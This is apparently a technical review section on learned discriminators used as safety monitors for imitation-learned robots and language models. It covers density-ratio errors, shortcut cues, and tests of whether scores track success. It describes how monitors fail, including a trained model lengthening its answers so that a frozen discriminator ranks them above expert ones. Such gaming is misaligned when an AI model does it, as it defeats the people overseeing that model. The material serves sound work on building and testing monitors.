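The simplest discriminator, a logistic regression with logit wx + b, can represent this answer exactly with w = 2m and b = 0. With m = 4, the correct slope w is 8. But if an engineer draws 1,000 samples from each side, there is a 94% chance that every expert value is positive and every policy value is negative. Any positive slope then classifies all the samples correctly, and a steeper slope always lowers the loss. No finite slope minimises the loss, so the slope the engineer gets depends on when training stopped. A slope of 80 would give x = −0.5 a logit of −40 instead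 of the correct −4.

Only samples on the "wrong" side of zero can stop the slope from growing. The table shows the average number of expert samples needed to get one.

| m | Correct slope | Divergence (nats) | Expert samples per value below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 741 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 3.5 million |

Choi and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to avoid this failure grows exponentially with m². Statisticians have long known the same problem in logistic regression, where they call it separation. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) draws a similar comparison for least-squares estimators, whose values outside the data are extrapolations rather than estimates.

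With a single measurement, the wrong slope does not change the ranking or the AUROC, because the score still rises with x. With several measurements, many different boundaries can separate the samples perfectly, so two discriminators with no training errors could disagree about whether a sharp turn at low speed is more expert-like than a gentle turn at high speed.

### The density chasm

In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call such a gap between two distributions a density chasm. When the gap is wide, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate even if it estimates the ratio poorly, so the loss hardly penalises the error. In the example with m = 4, reducing the slope from 8 to 4 would raise the average loss only from about 0.0001 to 0.0002, even with unlimited data.

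In their experiments, classifiers usually estimated ratios well when the divergence was below about 20 nats and often badly above that. This threshold is only a rule of thumb, because a classifier can also fail below it. In their own example, which compares a bell curve with a standard deviation of one millionth to one with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is only about 13 nats. The classifier had one adjustable parameter and could represent the correct ratio, and a grid search ruled out poor optimisation. With 10,000 samples, its estimate was still far from the correct value.

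More data reduces the error only slowly. In the same illustration, Rhodes and colleagues had to increase the number of samples exponentially to reduce the error linearly. In theory, too, some guaranteed estimates of a divergence are tight only when the sample size is exponential in the number of nats. If the required sample size were e raised to the divergence, 20 nats would take about 485 million samples. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) still describes density-ratio methods as hard to scale to complicated, widely separated distributions.

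A robot can reach a divergence of 20 nats without behaving very differently from its demonstrator. Divergences add up across independent measurements, so 40 measurements that each differ by one standard deviation are enough. They also add up over time. If the policy's choice of action diverges from the expert's by 0.1 nats per step, the gap is 30 nats for a discriminator that classifies complete 300-step deliveries, but it may be small enough to cause no difficulty for one that classifies single steps.

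The danger is greatest for discriminators trained against early, clumsy behaviour, which otherwise appeal as monitors because their training data contains more failures. Adding some competent policy runs to the negative examples narrows the gap between them and the expert data. If a tenth of the negatives follow the expert's distribution, no behaviour can be more than ten times as common in the expert data as in the negatives, and the divergence can't exceed 2.3 nats. But adding these runs conflicts with keeping successful runs out of the negatives to prevent memorisation, so the right proportion has to be found by testing.

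In practice, a discriminator can learn very quickly to separate demonstrations from the policy's motions. *NEAR* froze a simulated walking humanoid's policy at three stages of training and retrained the discriminator each time. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy within 75 updates, and its scores for the policy's motions fell to almost zero. A fresh monitor trained against a frozen policy is likely to do the same. Demonstrations held out of training can show whether the network has memorised the training demonstrations or found a real difference, which perfect accuracy alone can't. If they score as high as the ones it trained on, the difference is real, but the size of the estimated density ratio is still in doubt.

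### Ways across the chasm

Most remedies for density-ratio error give the classifier something between the two distributions to learn from. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) lists intermediate or auxiliary distributions, continuous paths from one distribution to the other, and shared feature maps.

Rhodes and colleagues' telescoping method blends expert and policy samples to create a chain of intermediate datasets. It trains a classifier on each neighbouring pair and multiplies the estimated ratios, so the intermediate densities cancel and leave the ratio between expert and policy. With four classifiers (m = 4), suitable blends have means of 2, 0 and −2. The divergence between neighbouring datasets is then 2 nats, compared with 32 between expert and policy. The correct slope for each classifier is 2, and the four slopes add up to the correct overall slope of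 8.

Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, object that each classifier learns from two neighbouring datasets but must later score samples from the far ends of the chain. They showed the problem with two narrow bell curves and three intermediate datasets. All four classifiers were accurate on their own data, but they were wrong on samples from the original curves, and so was their product. Rhodes and two colleagues had noticed this mismatch in 2020 but found that it did no harm in their experiments. All three also co-wrote the 2023 paper. The linear classifiers in the m = 4 example would extrapolate correctly because the true log ratios are straight lines, but neural networks are not guaranteed to.

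Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier to distinguish samples from the expert, the policy, and one or more auxiliary distributions that overlap with both. The log density ratio is the expert class's output minus the policy class's output. Because a single network learns from all the data, it has training examples from the expert, the policy, and the gap between them. For the delivery robot, the auxiliary data could include randomised driving. But if neither the demonstrator nor the policy ever drives down the stairs, the ratio there remains undefined, even if many random runs go there.

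Choi and colleagues' featurised method first trains an invertible network to map both sets of samples into one compact cloud, then estimates the density ratio there. An invertible map leaves this ratio unchanged. In a two-dimensional test with a divergence of 9 nats, the method gave much more accurate estimates. Srivastava and colleagues found that it worked poorly on their problems, and they point out that an invertible map can't bring the distributions any closer. The divergence in the two-dimensional test is therefore still 9 nats after the mapping, but the map may make the ratio easier for a particular network to learn, which would explain the better results.

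The relative density ratio avoids extreme values by comparing the expert with an equal mixture of expert and policy. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, use it to find where artificial data differ from real data:

$$r(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,p(x)+q(x)\,]}$$

The relative density ratio r always lies between 0 and 2. In the paper's tests it was easier to estimate than the ordinary ratio, although errors remained where data were scarce. A monitor doesn't need a separate estimator for r, because r is exactly twice the perfect discriminator's D. An engineer who doubts the logits can set the alarm on D, which converts logits of −4 and −40 to 0.018 and almost 0. However, D barely distinguishes a slightly odd step from a very odd one, and averages of D over a delivery have the same weakness.

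### What a regularised score measures

Regularisers also keep the logit from growing without limit, but they do so by preventing the network from reaching the exact ratio. Orsini and colleagues' version of spectral normalisation caps the stretch of each layer at 1. With ordinary activation functions, the logit then changes by at most 1 when the input moves by 1 unit. In the example with m = 4, the correct slope is 8 but the cap limits it to 1, so a typical expert value of x = 4 gets a logit of about 4 instead of 32. The gradient penalty works similarly but less strictly, by penalising slopes that differ from a target at sampled points. Weight decay and the bonus for uncertain outputs both pull scores towards 0.5.

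This limit matters when safe and unsafe behaviour produce similar measurements. Suppose the flower bed begins 0.3 metres from the path and the input gives position in metres. The logit can then fall by at most 0.3 as the robot moves from the path to the flower bed, for example lowering D from 0.5 to 0.43. If the input were in centimetres, the same regulariser would allow a drop of 30. An engineer therefore needs to know both which regulariser the training code used and how it scaled the inputs.

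*KlaskTron-IL* shows how far a stable discriminator can be from the formula. By the end of training, 99.65% of the policy's commands were at a speed limit five times the expert's, so a perfect discriminator could have been right almost every time, but the actual accuracy was 55–60%. One possible reason is that the researchers froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the policy's behaviour exceeded 75%, to keep training steady. When they varied only the distance between the player's peg and the ball, the logit ranked the distances perfectly but changed by no more than 0.09. A threshold set within such a narrow range would be sensitive to any small change in the other inputs.

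### Four checks before trusting the number

- Held-out demonstrations come first. The engineer should set aside complete deliveries, because neighbouring steps of one delivery are nearly identical and a random split of steps would hide memorisation. If the unused deliveries score clearly lower than the training ones, the discriminator needs more demonstrations, stronger regularisation or an earlier checkpoint. If the discriminator is already trained on everything, the demonstrator can record a few new deliveries with the same robot and joystick.

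- A sample-size curve shows whether the ratio has settled. The engineer trains discriminators on a quarter, a half and all of the data, for the same number of updates, and scores the same test cases with each. Scores for unused demonstrations that rise towards those of the training demonstrations mean that more data is curing memorisation. If accuracy on unused data is already near 100% but the logits still change a lot from one size to the next, the discriminator is probably facing a density chasm.

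- Several training runs with different random seeds show which scores depend on chance. In the *NEAR* experiments, artificially disturbed expert motions scored lower on average the further they were from the originals, but motions at the same distance received widely varying scores. Each run should also use a different random selection of demonstrations. In the example with m = 4, runs on the same separable data would all push the slope upwards, and their agreement would prove nothing.

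- A calibration plot shows, for each bin of scores, what share of the steps really came from the expert. The engineer should use equal numbers of steps from unused demonstrations and new policy runs, because an imbalance shifts every logit. In a density chasm almost every step scores near 0 or 1, and the plot can look excellent while the middle bins are empty. The low end needs the most data, since it is where the alarm will sit: among 2,000 steps that score 0.01, a calibrated discriminator would include only about 20 from the expert.

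## Finding which features the score depends on

A discriminator can pass all four of these checks and still be useless as a monitor. It can lower its loss by using any difference between the demonstrations and the policy's behaviour, whether or not the difference matters to the task. If the difference is consistent, it also appears in held-out demonstrations, so the discriminator looks accurate and well calibrated on new data. A feature that separates expert from policy but has nothing to do with the task is called a shortcut feature.

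### A score that depends on the lighting

Suppose the delivery robot has a light sensor. The demonstrator drove mostly by day and the robot practised mostly at night, so the corridor was bright in 90% of the demonstrator's steps and 10% of the robot's. Clipping a door frame makes up 0.1% of the demonstrator's steps and 1% of the robot's. If lighting and clipping are independent within each set of data, their log density ratios add up, and a perfect discriminator gives these logits:

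| | Bright corridor | Dark corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Careful driving | 2.21 | −2.19 |
| Clipping a door frame | −0.11 | −4.50 |

Darkness lowers the logit by 4.4 and clipping a door frame by 2.3. Careful driving at night therefore scores lower than clipping by day, and an alarm that catches daytime clipping also goes off throughout every night delivery. If the robot works half its hours in the dark, the AUROC for clipping is 75%, whereas it would be 100% without the light sensor.

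Accuracy doesn't show which features the score depends on. The discriminator classifies 90% of steps correctly, but so would a classifier that used only the lighting. One that used only clipping would get 50.5%. Rare failures contribute little to the loss, so a discriminator can be very accurate without learning much about them.

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) point out in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* that dependence on such cues tends to grow during training, because the policy's behaviour comes to resemble the expert's while the cue remains just as informative. Once the delivery robot clips door frames as rarely as the demonstrator, only the lighting still affects the logit. High accuracy against a policy that already performs well is therefore a warning sign that the discriminator relies on such cues.

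Recording methods can create cues too. *KlaskTron-IL* derives its human players' commands from changes in position, so each recorded command matches the movement almost exactly. A policy's commands pass through a motor with friction and delay, so they match the movement less closely, and a discriminator could use that difference to identify the policy.

Text has even more cues. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) trained a simple classifier on word counts from passages about financial risk, and it identified which of seven language models had written a passage 98.7% of the time. Armstrong then chose training examples for another model by two rules, one using source information and the other using a separate model's score. The two rules selected quite different examples, but the retrained models deteriorated at about the same rate, so source information gave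 no detectable advantage in judging a text's usefulness. With five runs per rule, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

### How TRAIL removes visual cues

Żołna, Reed and colleagues studied the problem with simulated robot arms that learned from camera images. People recorded 100 demonstrations of each task by steering the arm with a hand controller. The four main tasks were lifting a block, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block. Each episode lasted 200 steps and earned one point for every step at which the task was complete, so the results are average points rather than success rates.

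Ordinary GAIL could lift a block but failed at the harder tasks, even though the simulator showed the expert and the policy in the same surroundings. The researchers then deliberately added cues. In one experiment, the expert and the policy had grippers of different shades, one light and one dark. In another, the table held two extra blocks that the arm had no reason to touch. Ordinary discriminators memorised the 100 starting arrangements of blocks in the demonstrations and treated any other arrangement as the policy's.

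Their method, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode. The arm has barely moved by then, so anything that distinguishes the expert's opening frames from the policy's must be irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training reverses its objective on them. The discriminator maximises

$$G(\text{expert},\text{policy}) - \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big]\; G(\text{expert's opening},\text{policy's opening})$$

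where G is the usual GAIL objective, which rises as classification improves, and the indicator **1** is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to list the cues in advance.

The table gives the best average reward within 12 hours of training. The two columns differ only in the constraint on opening frames. In both, the researchers ended the policy's episodes early once the score stayed high, which keeps successful behaviour out of the negative examples.

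| Task | GAIL with shortened episodes | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block | about 165 | about 155 |
| Lifting a block with two others present | about 30 | about 180 |

The constraint made a very large difference with the extra blocks but little without them. Its effect also depended on data augmentation, which randomly changes the brightness, cropping and rotation of the training images. Without augmentation, TRAIL fell from 180 points to about 10. Spectral normalisation, the best regulariser in the comparison by Orsini and colleagues, helped GAIL slightly, but GAIL still failed with the extra blocks. A discriminator needs to use block positions in the image to recognise a successful lift, and a general-purpose regulariser does not specify which blocks to ignore.

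The most direct evidence that the discriminator used block positions as a cue comes from an experiment that changed only the data. Żołna and colleagues started the policy's training episodes from the block arrangements in the demonstrations, so that positions no longer distinguished the policy's episodes from the demonstrations. GAIL with shortened episodes then did much better with the same discriminator design.

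"Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning" (TRAIL) also tests an artificial score that gives every expert frame 1 and every policy frame 0, whatever the arm is doing. On the plain lifting task, a policy trained with this score still got about half as much task reward as one trained with TRAIL, presumably because it also learned from stored demonstrations, whose frames all scored 1. Used as a monitor, the artificial score would give 0 to everything the robot did. TRAIL's own results are also policy rewards, so they don't show how well its discriminator would detect failures.

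The constraint removes only cues that are visible at the start, which is its main limitation for a monitor. Early frames from a delivery robot waiting in the lobby show the lighting but not the joystick's speed range. Using more frames would cover more cues, but performance gradually fell beyond about 20 frames, probably because later frames show the task itself.

The opening frames also provide an easy test for an already trained discriminator. If it separates the two sources well above chance before either has acted, it is using a cue other than their behaviour.

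### Penalising cues that vary between settings

*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) relies instead on the idea that a relevant feature should separate expert from policy equally well in every setting, whereas a shortcut may work in one and fail in another.

Suppose the engineer also collects data in a second building, where both the demonstrator and the robot drove half their steps in bright light. With equal amounts of data from the two buildings, brightness makes up 70% of the expert's steps and 30% of the policy's, so lighting contributes ±0.85 to the logit. That is too little for the first building, where the best value is ±2.20, and too much for the second, where it is 0. The regulariser penalises this mismatch. It multiplies every logit ℓ by a number w and checks whether moving w away from 1 would lower the loss in each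 setting e:

$$\sum_e \left[ L_e(\ell) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial L_e(w\ell)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here L_e is the loss in that setting and λ is the penalty's strength. Ignoring the lighting removes the mismatch, but clipping can still influence the score if it separates expert from policy equally well in both buildings.

The method assumes that the data come from different settings. Ovinnikov and Buhmann say that either varied demonstrators or a replay buffer of past policies can provide these. But with a replay buffer, the penalty could suppress clipping and keep the joystick cue, which is the opposite of the intended effect. This is because clipping becomes less informative as the policy improves, while the joystick's speed range separates expert from policy equally well throughout. They also say that the settings don't need labels, but if a program pools the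 two buildings, ±0.85 is already the best value for the pooled data, so the penalty is zero and the cue remains. An engineer should therefore label the settings, and choose ones in which the suspected cue varies while the meaning of good driving stays the same.

The experiments measured how well the trained policies performed. These are GAIL's average scores on four simulated robots, with a policy trained by soft actor-critic:

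| Robot | No regulariser | Gradient penalty | Invariance penalty | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,163 | 3,292 | 4,291 | 4,304 |
| HalfCheetah | 942 | 1,983 | 2,353 | 9,019 |
| Hopper | 3,080 | 2,819 | 3,316 | 1,710 |
| Walker2d | 3,129 | 3,076 | 3,705 | 3,985 |

Across GAIL and AIRL, with two ways of training the policy, the invariance penalty gave a better average score than no regulariser in all 16 comparisons, although individual scores varied widely. The results were much weaker on a navigation task in which different experts took different detours, the experiment that best fits the method's assumption. Ovinnikov and Buhmann's figures show the penalty beating the unregularised version in only 16 of 32 comparisons there, although they describe the benefit as consistent.

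The robot tasks had no known shortcut, and the penalty helped even with PPO, which keeps no replay buffer. The penalty may therefore have worked as an ordinary regulariser. Anyone using it for a monitor would still have to test whether the score depended on the cue.

### Restricting the discriminator to named features

The simplest way to stop a discriminator from using the light sensor is to disconnect the sensor. Text has too many cues to remove one at a time, so *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) lists the features that the discriminator may use. Its method, PARED, describes each response with eight numbers. Two are scores from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness, given by another language model, five are the shares of different topics, and the last is the response's length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers,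 their squares and their pairwise products, so it has 44 weights, few enough for a person to read.

The demonstrations were answers by GPT-5.1, some written for adults and some for children, and each audience had a separate discriminator. The discriminators distinguished these answers from a smaller model's with AUROCs of 83% for adults and 91% for children. Wiliński and colleagues then used the discriminators to choose the best of 16 answers from the smaller model. A judge model preferred the chosen answer to a random one in only 58% of the comparisons it decided consistently.

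One likely reason is that the 16 answers were often similar. Another is that the discriminators had partly learned to tell the two models apart. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the demonstrators' instructions and one with neutral instructions, the AUROC fell from 87.5% for the two audiences combined to 67.6%. Named features can also carry information about which model wrote an answer.

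Reading the weights did expose one shortcut, length, which a discriminator built by Damani and colleagues also relied on. When Wiliński and colleagues trained a model against frozen discriminators, its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. In the adult discriminator, the same increase adds about 2.4 to the logit through the two pure length terms, which multiplies the odds of "expert" more than tenfold. By the end of training, the discriminators' AUROC was below 8%, so they usually ranked the model's answers above the expert's. Retraining the discriminators alongside the model kept the average length at about 650 tokens.

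These are the trained models' win rates against the original model. The two rows come from separate evaluations, so small differences between them mean little.

| Features | Frozen discriminators | Retrained discriminators |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

A saved monitor is a frozen discriminator, so leaving out length is safer unless length signals a failure. Another useful check is whether the discriminator adds anything to its own inputs. Training on the plain average of helpfulness and harmlessness did worse than PARED with one model family (73.8% against 85.8%) and better with another (75.9% against 61.8%).

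Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, keep the whole text and change the training data instead. They worried that a discriminator comparing GPT-4's demonstrations with a small model's answers would learn verb choices and formatting, so they fine-tuned the small model on the demonstrations and used its answers as positives and the original model's answers as negatives. Of the three combinations they tried, this one produced the discriminator that was best at choosing among sampled answers. For a monitor, the disadvantage is that the positives include the fine-tuned model's mistakes. The monitor can also still use any phrasing that the fine-tuned model copied from GPT-4 as a cue.

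### Testing a suspected cue

**One test changes the cue and holds the behaviour fixed.** In the lighting example, the engineer takes a recording of a careful delivery, changes the light readings from bright to dark, and scores it again. The logit falls by 4.4. To judge whether that is large, the engineer compares it with the drop for a known failure, which is 2.3 here. The new readings should be values that both sources produced. Camera images are harder to edit convincingly, so driving the same route again at night may be better.

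*KlaskTron-IL* similarly varied the distance to the ball and held everything else fixed. The paper calls this a sensitivity analysis and doesn't claim that it explains why the policy failed. Varying the commanded speed from 0.2 to 1.0 metres per second in the same way would test the researchers' suspicion that the discriminator relied on the size of the actions.

The usual way to change the cue in text is to rewrite the response, but a rewrite may leave some cues in place. In Armstrong's experiment, paraphrasing cut the accuracy of identifying the model from 98.7% to 53.1%, and rewriting in another style cut it to 29.0%. Translating the text into another language and back barely affected accuracy. After each of these rewrites, a second classifier still separated machine text from human text almost perfectly.

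The classifiers in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), unlike Armstrong's, were about as accurate on paraphrased text as on the originals, because they had trained on paraphrases. Armstrong's had trained on original passages, and when Armstrong added rewritten text to the training data, accuracy returned to over 99%. Paraphrasing can therefore reveal what an existing discriminator depends on, but training a new one on paraphrases won't remove the information about the source.

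One test keeps the cue fixed and corrupts the behaviour. The demonstrator drives the usual route by day, with the usual joystick, and deliberately clips a padded door frame. A useful score should fall. In the example it drops from 0.90 to 0.47, so it depends partly on clipping, though the lighting affects it more. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the same idea in training, with negative examples that keep the expert's style but contain reasoning errors. If the engineer edits recordings instead of staging failures, some copies should get harmless edits of the same size, because a score that also falls for those is responding to the editing.

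The engineer trains a second classifier on the light readings alone and compares its accuracy with the full discriminator's. In the example, both reach 90%, so lighting is enough to explain the discriminator's accuracy.

Researchers in language inference have used this test for years and found that it can mislead in both directions. In their task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first supports the second, and the partial test hides the first sentence. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that data can contain shortcuts even when the score is low. When one word from the hidden sentence was added, a model could solve 15% of the examples that had seemed free of shortcuts. Cues can also work only in combination, so testing them one at a time may miss them.

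A high score from a model trained on the cue alone doesn't prove that the full discriminator relies on that cue either. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) edited the sentence hidden from the partial-input model so that the shortcut gave the wrong answer, and the full models still got most of these cases right. Training on the cue alone is therefore a good way to find cues the discriminator might rely on, and changing a cue in the full discriminator's input shows whether it does.

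### What restriction costs

A restricted discriminator gives the same score to any two behaviours with the same features. If the delivery robot's monitor receives only speed, distance to the nearest wall and progress along the route, the score won't change when the parcel falls off. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in PARED, which can't learn any part of the demonstrated behaviour that its features leave out.

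*AMP* (2021), a method for animating simulated characters, shows how restricting a discriminator's inputs can be sensible for training but poor for safety. Its discriminator receives joint rotations, velocities and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body. The designers left out anything specific to the task so that they could reuse one set of motions for many tasks. The score can be used to detect a stumbling walk, but not to distinguish a graceful walk towards the top of a staircase from a graceful walk anywhere else, because both have the same features.

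A simple discriminator can also miss failures that its features reveal. PARED's discriminator compares only the averages of the features, their squares and their products. Suppose a similar monitor for the delivery robot uses its distance from the nearest person. The demonstrator keeps 40 centimetres away in half the steps and 60 in the other half. The robot keeps 50 centimetres away in 96% of its steps and 100 in 2%, and hits someone, at a distance of 0, in the remaining 2%. The two sets of distances have the same average and the same average square, so the best discriminator of this kind scores every step 0.5, including the collisions. A more flexible discriminator with the same input would score the collisions 0.

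A cue can affect the score even when it isn't on the list of features. PARED's helpfulness ratings come from a language model, and *DynaCF* (2026) describes how such models can give responses higher ratings for length, formatting and confident wording. Length could therefore still affect the score through helpfulness after the engineer removes it as a feature. The engineer can check this by padding a response without improving it and scoring it again.

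A network can also learn which features to discard. *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (2021) puts a preprocessor in front of the discriminator, intended to remove differences between the expert's surroundings and the learner's while keeping information about progress towards the goal. The engineer doesn't have to list the features by hand, but then has no record of what the monitor can no longer detect.

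With named features, the engineer can at least make that list before deployment. For each failure that matters, the engineer writes down which feature would change and stages an example to confirm that the score falls. Detecting a falling parcel, for instance, would need a weight sensor. Failures that nobody thought of won't be on the list, so a restricted discriminator needs a second detector that uses all the sensor readings.

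## Testing whether the score tracks task success

Even a discriminator that relies on sensible features may fail to separate good runs from bad ones. The direct test is to collect runs with known outcomes and check whether the successes score higher than the failures. The most thorough tests use language models, because a program can grade thousands of their answers in minutes, whereas a delivery robot might take months to produce enough failures.

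### Putting correctness into the labels

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar ran the most detailed of these tests in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a discriminator, which they call a critic, on written step-by-step solutions. They used three sets of questions: GSM8K (school maths problems), MedReason (medical exam questions) and MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions from many fields). People wrote the solutions for GSM8K, and language models wrote them for the other two. The critic gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability D, and the score is the logit of D, without AIRL's split into g and h.

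Fanconi and colleagues rejected the usual expert-versus-policy labels because these encourage a critic to recognise writing style instead of sound reasoning. They labelled the solutions like this, so that 1 means "sound" and no longer "expert":

| Solution | Label |
|---|---|
| Written by the expert | 1 |
| Written by the model, with the same final answer as the expert's | 1 |
| Written by the model, with a different final answer | 0 |
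| Written by the expert, with errors inserted afterwards | 0 |

Both authors' writing now appears under both labels, so recognising the author helps the critic much less. For the school maths problems, the inserted errors were flipped arithmetic signs, slightly altered numbers, and final answers replaced with an intermediate result. For the other two sets, a language model wrote plausible reasoning leading to each wrong option.

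R-AIRL compares the model's answer with the expert's, which checks correctness whenever the expert is right. Fanconi and colleagues say the method needs no external verifier because it learns from demonstrations alone, but this comparison still gives the critic labels that reflect task success. The results therefore show what a critic can learn from such labels, which is different from what an ordinary GAIL discriminator learns.

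The difference shows up in the formula for a perfect critic. Take a group of solutions that the critic can't tell apart. Suppose the expert's solutions in the group are always right and the policy's are right with probability p. With equal numbers of expert and policy solutions and no inserted errors, the best score for the group is

$$D^* = \frac{\rho_E + p\,\rho_\pi}{\rho_E + \rho_\pi}$$

where ρ_E and ρ_π are the group's shares of the expert's and the policy's solutions. If p is 1, the score is 1 however rarely the expert writes that way. The delivery robot's correct detour, which scored 0.2 under the usual labels, would score 1 under these. If the expert never writes such solutions, the score is p, which is exactly what a safety monitor should report. Resemblance still has some influence: if both write the solutions equally often and the policy's are right half the time, the score is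 0.75 instead of 0.5.

### What the new labels changed

Fanconi and colleagues introduced the new labels one step at a time, using a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the school maths problems. The AUROC here measures how well the critic separates correct solutions from incorrect ones. The reranking gain is the increase in accuracy, in percentage points, when the critic picks among sampled answers instead of one being picked at random.

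| Labels | Policy's accuracy | Reranking gain | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert versus policy | 31% | 4 | 62% | 8% |
| Answer agreement | 56% | 8 | 77% | 22% |
| Also altered numbers | 58% | 10 | 78% | 34% |
| Also swapped answers | 56% | 15 | 84% | 27% |
| Also flipped signs | 56% | 18 | 85% | 31% |

The score's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 with the usual labels to 0.47 with answer agreement and 0.54 with all the inserted errors. Using all the errors also lowered the score's correlation with format from 0.28 to 0.11.

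The policy and the critic were trained together in a separate run for each row, so the critics probably scored different sets of answers. This makes the jump from 62% to 77% hard to interpret, because the policy's accuracy also changed a great deal. The rise from 77% to 85% is better evidence, since the policies in those two rows were equally accurate.

The first row is also above 50%, so source labels carry some information about correctness. This is because one way a weak policy differs from an expert is by being wrong. Source labels still carry much less of this information than labels that mark wrong answers directly.

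### Ranking well and being calibrated

As the ranking improved, the calibration error rose from 8% to 31%. Ranking can easily improve while calibration gets worse. Suppose five deliveries succeed and score 0.95, and five fail and score 0.85. The AUROC is 100%, but the failed deliveries were each given an 85% chance of success, and the calibration error is 45%. If every delivery scored 0.5 instead, the calibration error would be zero and the AUROC 50%. The low error in the first row of the table therefore doesn't show that the critic can tell success from failure. A critic that scored every answer 0.31, that policy's success rate, would have had no calibration error.

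Results for larger models show the same split. In each pair below, the two critics rank almost equally well:

| Model and questions | Tokens labelled in training | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Last only | 69.9% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Every one | 71.4% | 45.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | Last only | 68.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | Every fifteenth | 70.8% | 39.7% |

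An engineer can fix the discriminator's calibration without retraining it. The usual method is to fit a rising curve from scores to observed success rates on labelled runs, then read probabilities off the curve. In the ten-delivery example, the curve would map 0.95 to 1 and 0.85 to 0. A strictly rising curve keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't improve a poor AUROC.

The repaired scores also become inaccurate when the success rate changes. Suppose an engineer calibrates the monitor on test runs of which half succeed, and the robot then succeeds 90% of the time in service. If successes and failures each look the same as before, the odds of success at every score are nine times what they were in the tests. A score of 0.2 then means a 69% chance of success, and an operator who read it as a 20% chance would stop many good deliveries.

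### Choosing among answers to one question

Reranking tests whether the critic's scores can separate better from worse answers to the same question, which an AUROC over a whole question set can hide. Fanconi and colleagues tried reranking with three models, three question sets and three versions of the critic. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers beat a random pick in 26 of the 27 combinations.

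The median gain was a modest 2.5 percentage points. The largest was 17.4 points, for a Qwen2.5-7B policy that got 38.4% of the school maths problems right without reranking and 55.7% with it. That is still far below the 85.8% that the same model reached without reranking when its critic had trained on last-token labels. Only Llama3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro got worse, by one point.

Fanconi and colleagues also compared the critic with methods that need no critic. These are the gains in percentage points on the school maths problems, for answers from a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on the demonstrations:

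| Answers to choose from | Model's own confidence | Majority vote | Critic | Vote weighted by critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 16.4 |

With 16 answers, a plain majority vote does better than the critic, and adding the critic to the vote improves the result by less than a point. The row for two answers is the most relevant to a delivery robot, which makes each delivery only once and so has nothing to vote on.

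That row also gives a limit on how well the critic ranks answers within a question. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p, and a correct answer outscores an incorrect one with probability A. Two sampled answers include one right and one wrong with probability 2p(1−p), and only then does the choice matter. Compared with a random pick, the critic raises accuracy by

$$p(1-p)(2A-1)$$

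The model's overall accuracy was 70.1%, so p(1−p) can average at most 0.21 across the questions. A gain of 0.06 then requires an average A of at least 64%, which is clearly better than guessing.

The critic trained on every token did worse on MMLU-Pro. Using it to choose between two answers lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, so its A was about 50%, but its AUROC over the whole question set was 60.2%. A critic whose score mostly reflected how hard the question was would produce this pattern, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models' answers.

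Critics also transferred well. Fanconi and colleagues took critics from two other models, trained on each of the three question sets, and used them to rerank the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's answers. All 18 combinations improved accuracy, by 1.9 to 13.0 points. The critics may have learned something general about sound reasoning, or they may have learned to detect unfinished or badly formatted answers, which tend to be wrong on any subject. A test that compared only complete, well-formatted answers would distinguish these explanations.

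### Locating the error

A monitor would be more useful if it showed where a run went wrong. To test whether the critic's score can do this, Fanconi and colleagues took correct maths solutions and changed one number or arithmetic sign in each, leaving the final answer alone. They looked for the largest drop in the score from one token to the next. The table shows how often that drop fell close to the change for critics trained on every token. The rate expected by chance is in brackets.

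| Model behind the critic | Within 1 token | Within 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6% (11.4%) | 54.9% (31.3%) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8% (12.1%) | 80.6% (33.1%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0% (11.7%) | 70.3% (31.8%) |

The paper's main figure of 86.1% comes from a critic trained on every fifteenth token. Chance alone would give 56% with such coarse steps, so the results within one token are much stronger evidence that the score responds to the error itself.

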